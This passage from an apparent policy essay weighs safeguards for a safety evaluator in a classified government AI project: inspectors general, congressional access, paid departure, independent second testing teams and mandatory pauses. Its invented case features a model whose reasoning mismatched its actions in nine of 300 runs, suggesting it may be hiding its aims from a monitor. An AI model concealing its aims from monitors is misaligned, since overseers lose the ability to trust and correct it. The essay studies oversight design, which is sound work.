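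This works only if the evaluators feel safe disagreeing. If fear cut the rate of disagreement to 10 per cent for unsafe systems and 5 per cent for safe ones, the chance that a unanimously approved system was unsafe would be about 27 per cent. The example also treats the three evaluators as independent, but colleagues who rely on the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, so even the 4 per cent figure is optimistic. Managers could also choose evaluators who were likely to agree, unless someone outside the project made the choice.

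### An inspector general and Congress

An inspector general could hear a researcher's evidence in full, which is especially valuable in a classified project. The inspector would need more than existing law guarantees: technical staff, automatic entry to every compartment, copies of the test results, and a duty to report serious disputes to Congress. Existing inspectors mostly check whether officials followed the rules. But a dispute over a safety declaration is usually about what the evidence means, so the inspector might have to ask the second team to repeat the tests.

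An inspector with access to a secret program can get it changed, as John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, did in 2004. He reviewed the agency's secret interrogation of terrorism suspects and found that some interrogators had gone beyond what the Justice Department had approved. Within weeks the CIA's director suspended the harshest methods, though the agency later resumed some of them. In 2007 a new director ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's office. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors, as Trump did in 2025.

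Access for Congress can also be of little use without expert help. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned in a secret briefing that the government was monitoring communications without warrants. He could not discuss it with his staff, and he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme. The public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later. A senator who heard about a disputed test of an AI model would be in much the same position unless the committee had experts with security clearances working for it.

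### Paying people to leave

Researchers in a sole project have no rival employer to join, but the government could guarantee them a tolerable life after they resign. It might pay a leaver's salary for two or three years, give her research work and computing power at a university or government testing body, and let her keep her clearance unless an independent panel found a security reason to withdraw it. This would restore researchers' bargaining power and make punishment for dissent less harmful. No government seems to have offered this to researchers doing secret work. The nearest precedents are the salaried seats in Parliament that British ministers keep when they resign, and the university chairs that let Bethe and others continue arguing.

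In the bargaining example, the researcher who would lose 9 by leaving kept quiet, while one who would lose between 1 and 6 objected and won. The guarantee should therefore reduce the first researcher's loss to between 1 and 6, so that leaving is bearable but still unattractive.

The guarantee would not help if the leaders were happy to lose her. In the version of the example where they lose 3 if she leaves and 5 if the project is delayed, they let her go. An automatic outside review each time someone used the guarantee would change that if it added more than 2 to their loss from her departure. The review would also make it harder to use the money to keep critics comfortably out of the way, as Colombia did with its dollar pensions. So would a rule that anyone leaving must give the inspector general her reasons in writing before receiving any money.

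If misconduct cancelled the guarantee, leaders could most easily get around it by dismissing a dissenter for misconduct before she resigned. An outside body would therefore have to decide whether the misconduct was real and serious enough to cancel the guarantee.

### An evaluator refuses to sign

In this invented case, a government department runs a classified sole project with all of these arrangements. The leadership wants to declare a new model safe enough to help train its successor, and the declaration is due in ten days. One evaluator must certify that the model does not hide its aims from the monitoring system. In nine of 300 test runs, the model's written reasoning did not match its actions. Her managers blame a fault in the test. She thinks the model may have been hiding something and refuses to sign.

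Her manager could ask a colleague to sign that afternoon, so the rules would have to record her refusal and treat it as final for that signature. Her written dissent would then go with the declaration. An embedded evaluator could look at the nine runs within a day or two, if allowed to talk to her without telling her managers. The second team could repeat the 300 runs with a different monitor in perhaps a week, which would provide the only new evidence about who was right.

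The remaining safeguards are too slow. A review like the nuclear commission's takes months. Under the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence staff, a warning can take 21 days to reach Congress, and by then the model would have been training its successor for 11 days. Meanwhile, a security officer could suspend the researcher's clearance at any time, for example for discussing the runs with the wrong colleague.

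A registered refusal would have to start an automatic 21-day pause, counted from the day the researcher refuses. That would be long enough for the second team to finish and for the warning to reach Congress. During the pause, the inspector general would have to approve any action against her clearance.

| Safeguard | What it could do for her | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Written dissent | Tell everyone who receives the declaration | Officials who decide who may read it |
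| Embedded evaluator | Check the nine runs within days | Officials who grant the evaluator's clearance and access |
| Second safety team | Repeat the tests in about a week | Whoever controls its budget and access to the model |
| Dissent procedure | Get her an expert answer, probably too late | The department's senior managers |
| Inspector general | Take the warning to Congress within 21 days | The president, by dismissing the inspector |
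| Paid departure | Make her threat to resign believable | Whoever decides that she committed misconduct |

Almost every name in the last column belongs to someone who works for the president. If the project's head alone wanted to hurry, the safeguards could do a good deal, because other officials would have little reason to help him. But if the president wanted the system, the president could remove the inspector, withdraw the evaluator's access and restrict who read the dissent. Because one person can disable all six safeguards, they offer much less protection than their number suggests.

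Some substitutes for exit could be controlled by someone other than whoever runs the project. Congress could approve money years in advance for a second team and for researchers who leave. In a multinational project, each founding government could choose its own evaluators, whom Washington could not dismiss. Judges could appoint the inspector. Until 1999, a panel of federal judges chose the independent counsels who investigated senior officials, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1988. The Court has since given presidents more power to dismiss officials, so a similar law might not be upheld today. Outside checks would be easier in a privately run project, because the government protecting the dissenter would not also be her employer.

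### Delay, leaks and vetoes

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that a foreign rival might be only weeks behind. If the project issued six declarations a year and half of them met a refusal, three pauses of 21 days would take up 63 days, or about a sixth of the year. Some of that time would overlap with other work, but the delay would still matter a lot if the rival is reckless. Whether the pauses are worthwhile depends on how often a refusal points to a real fault. In the earlier example, the leaders lost 5 from a delay and 40 from releasing an unsafe system, so a pause is worthwhile if more than one refusal in eight is justified and the extra tests find the fault. An emergency override, signed by the project's head and sent to Congress the same day, would cover the rare case where a three-week delay would be disastrous.

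Outsiders with access give foreign spies more people to recruit. METR had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. A sole project would have no domestic competitor, and evaluators could work on devices that stay in the building, as they did at OpenAI. The added risk seems small in a project that already trusts hundreds of its own staff, but a second team with a full copy of the model's weights would be a more serious target. That team could instead use the project's own copy through a secure connection, though this would let managers see more of what it does.

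A stubborn minority might also use refusals to stop work it dislikes for other reasons, such as military use, but nobody in the invented case has a veto. A refusal leads to a 21-day pause, a second set of tests and a warning to Congress, after which the project's head can go ahead in his own name, as Griffin did in 2006. If the same evaluator refused every time, colleagues would discount her, much as Johnson's advisers discounted their devil's advocate, and a limit of one pause per declaration would keep several evaluators from refusing in turn. People who think one bad system could kill millions may find this too weak and prefer to require two or three independent signatures before any release. That would give a few unelected specialists power over an elected government's decision, and the leadership would have a strong reason to choose specialists who always sign.
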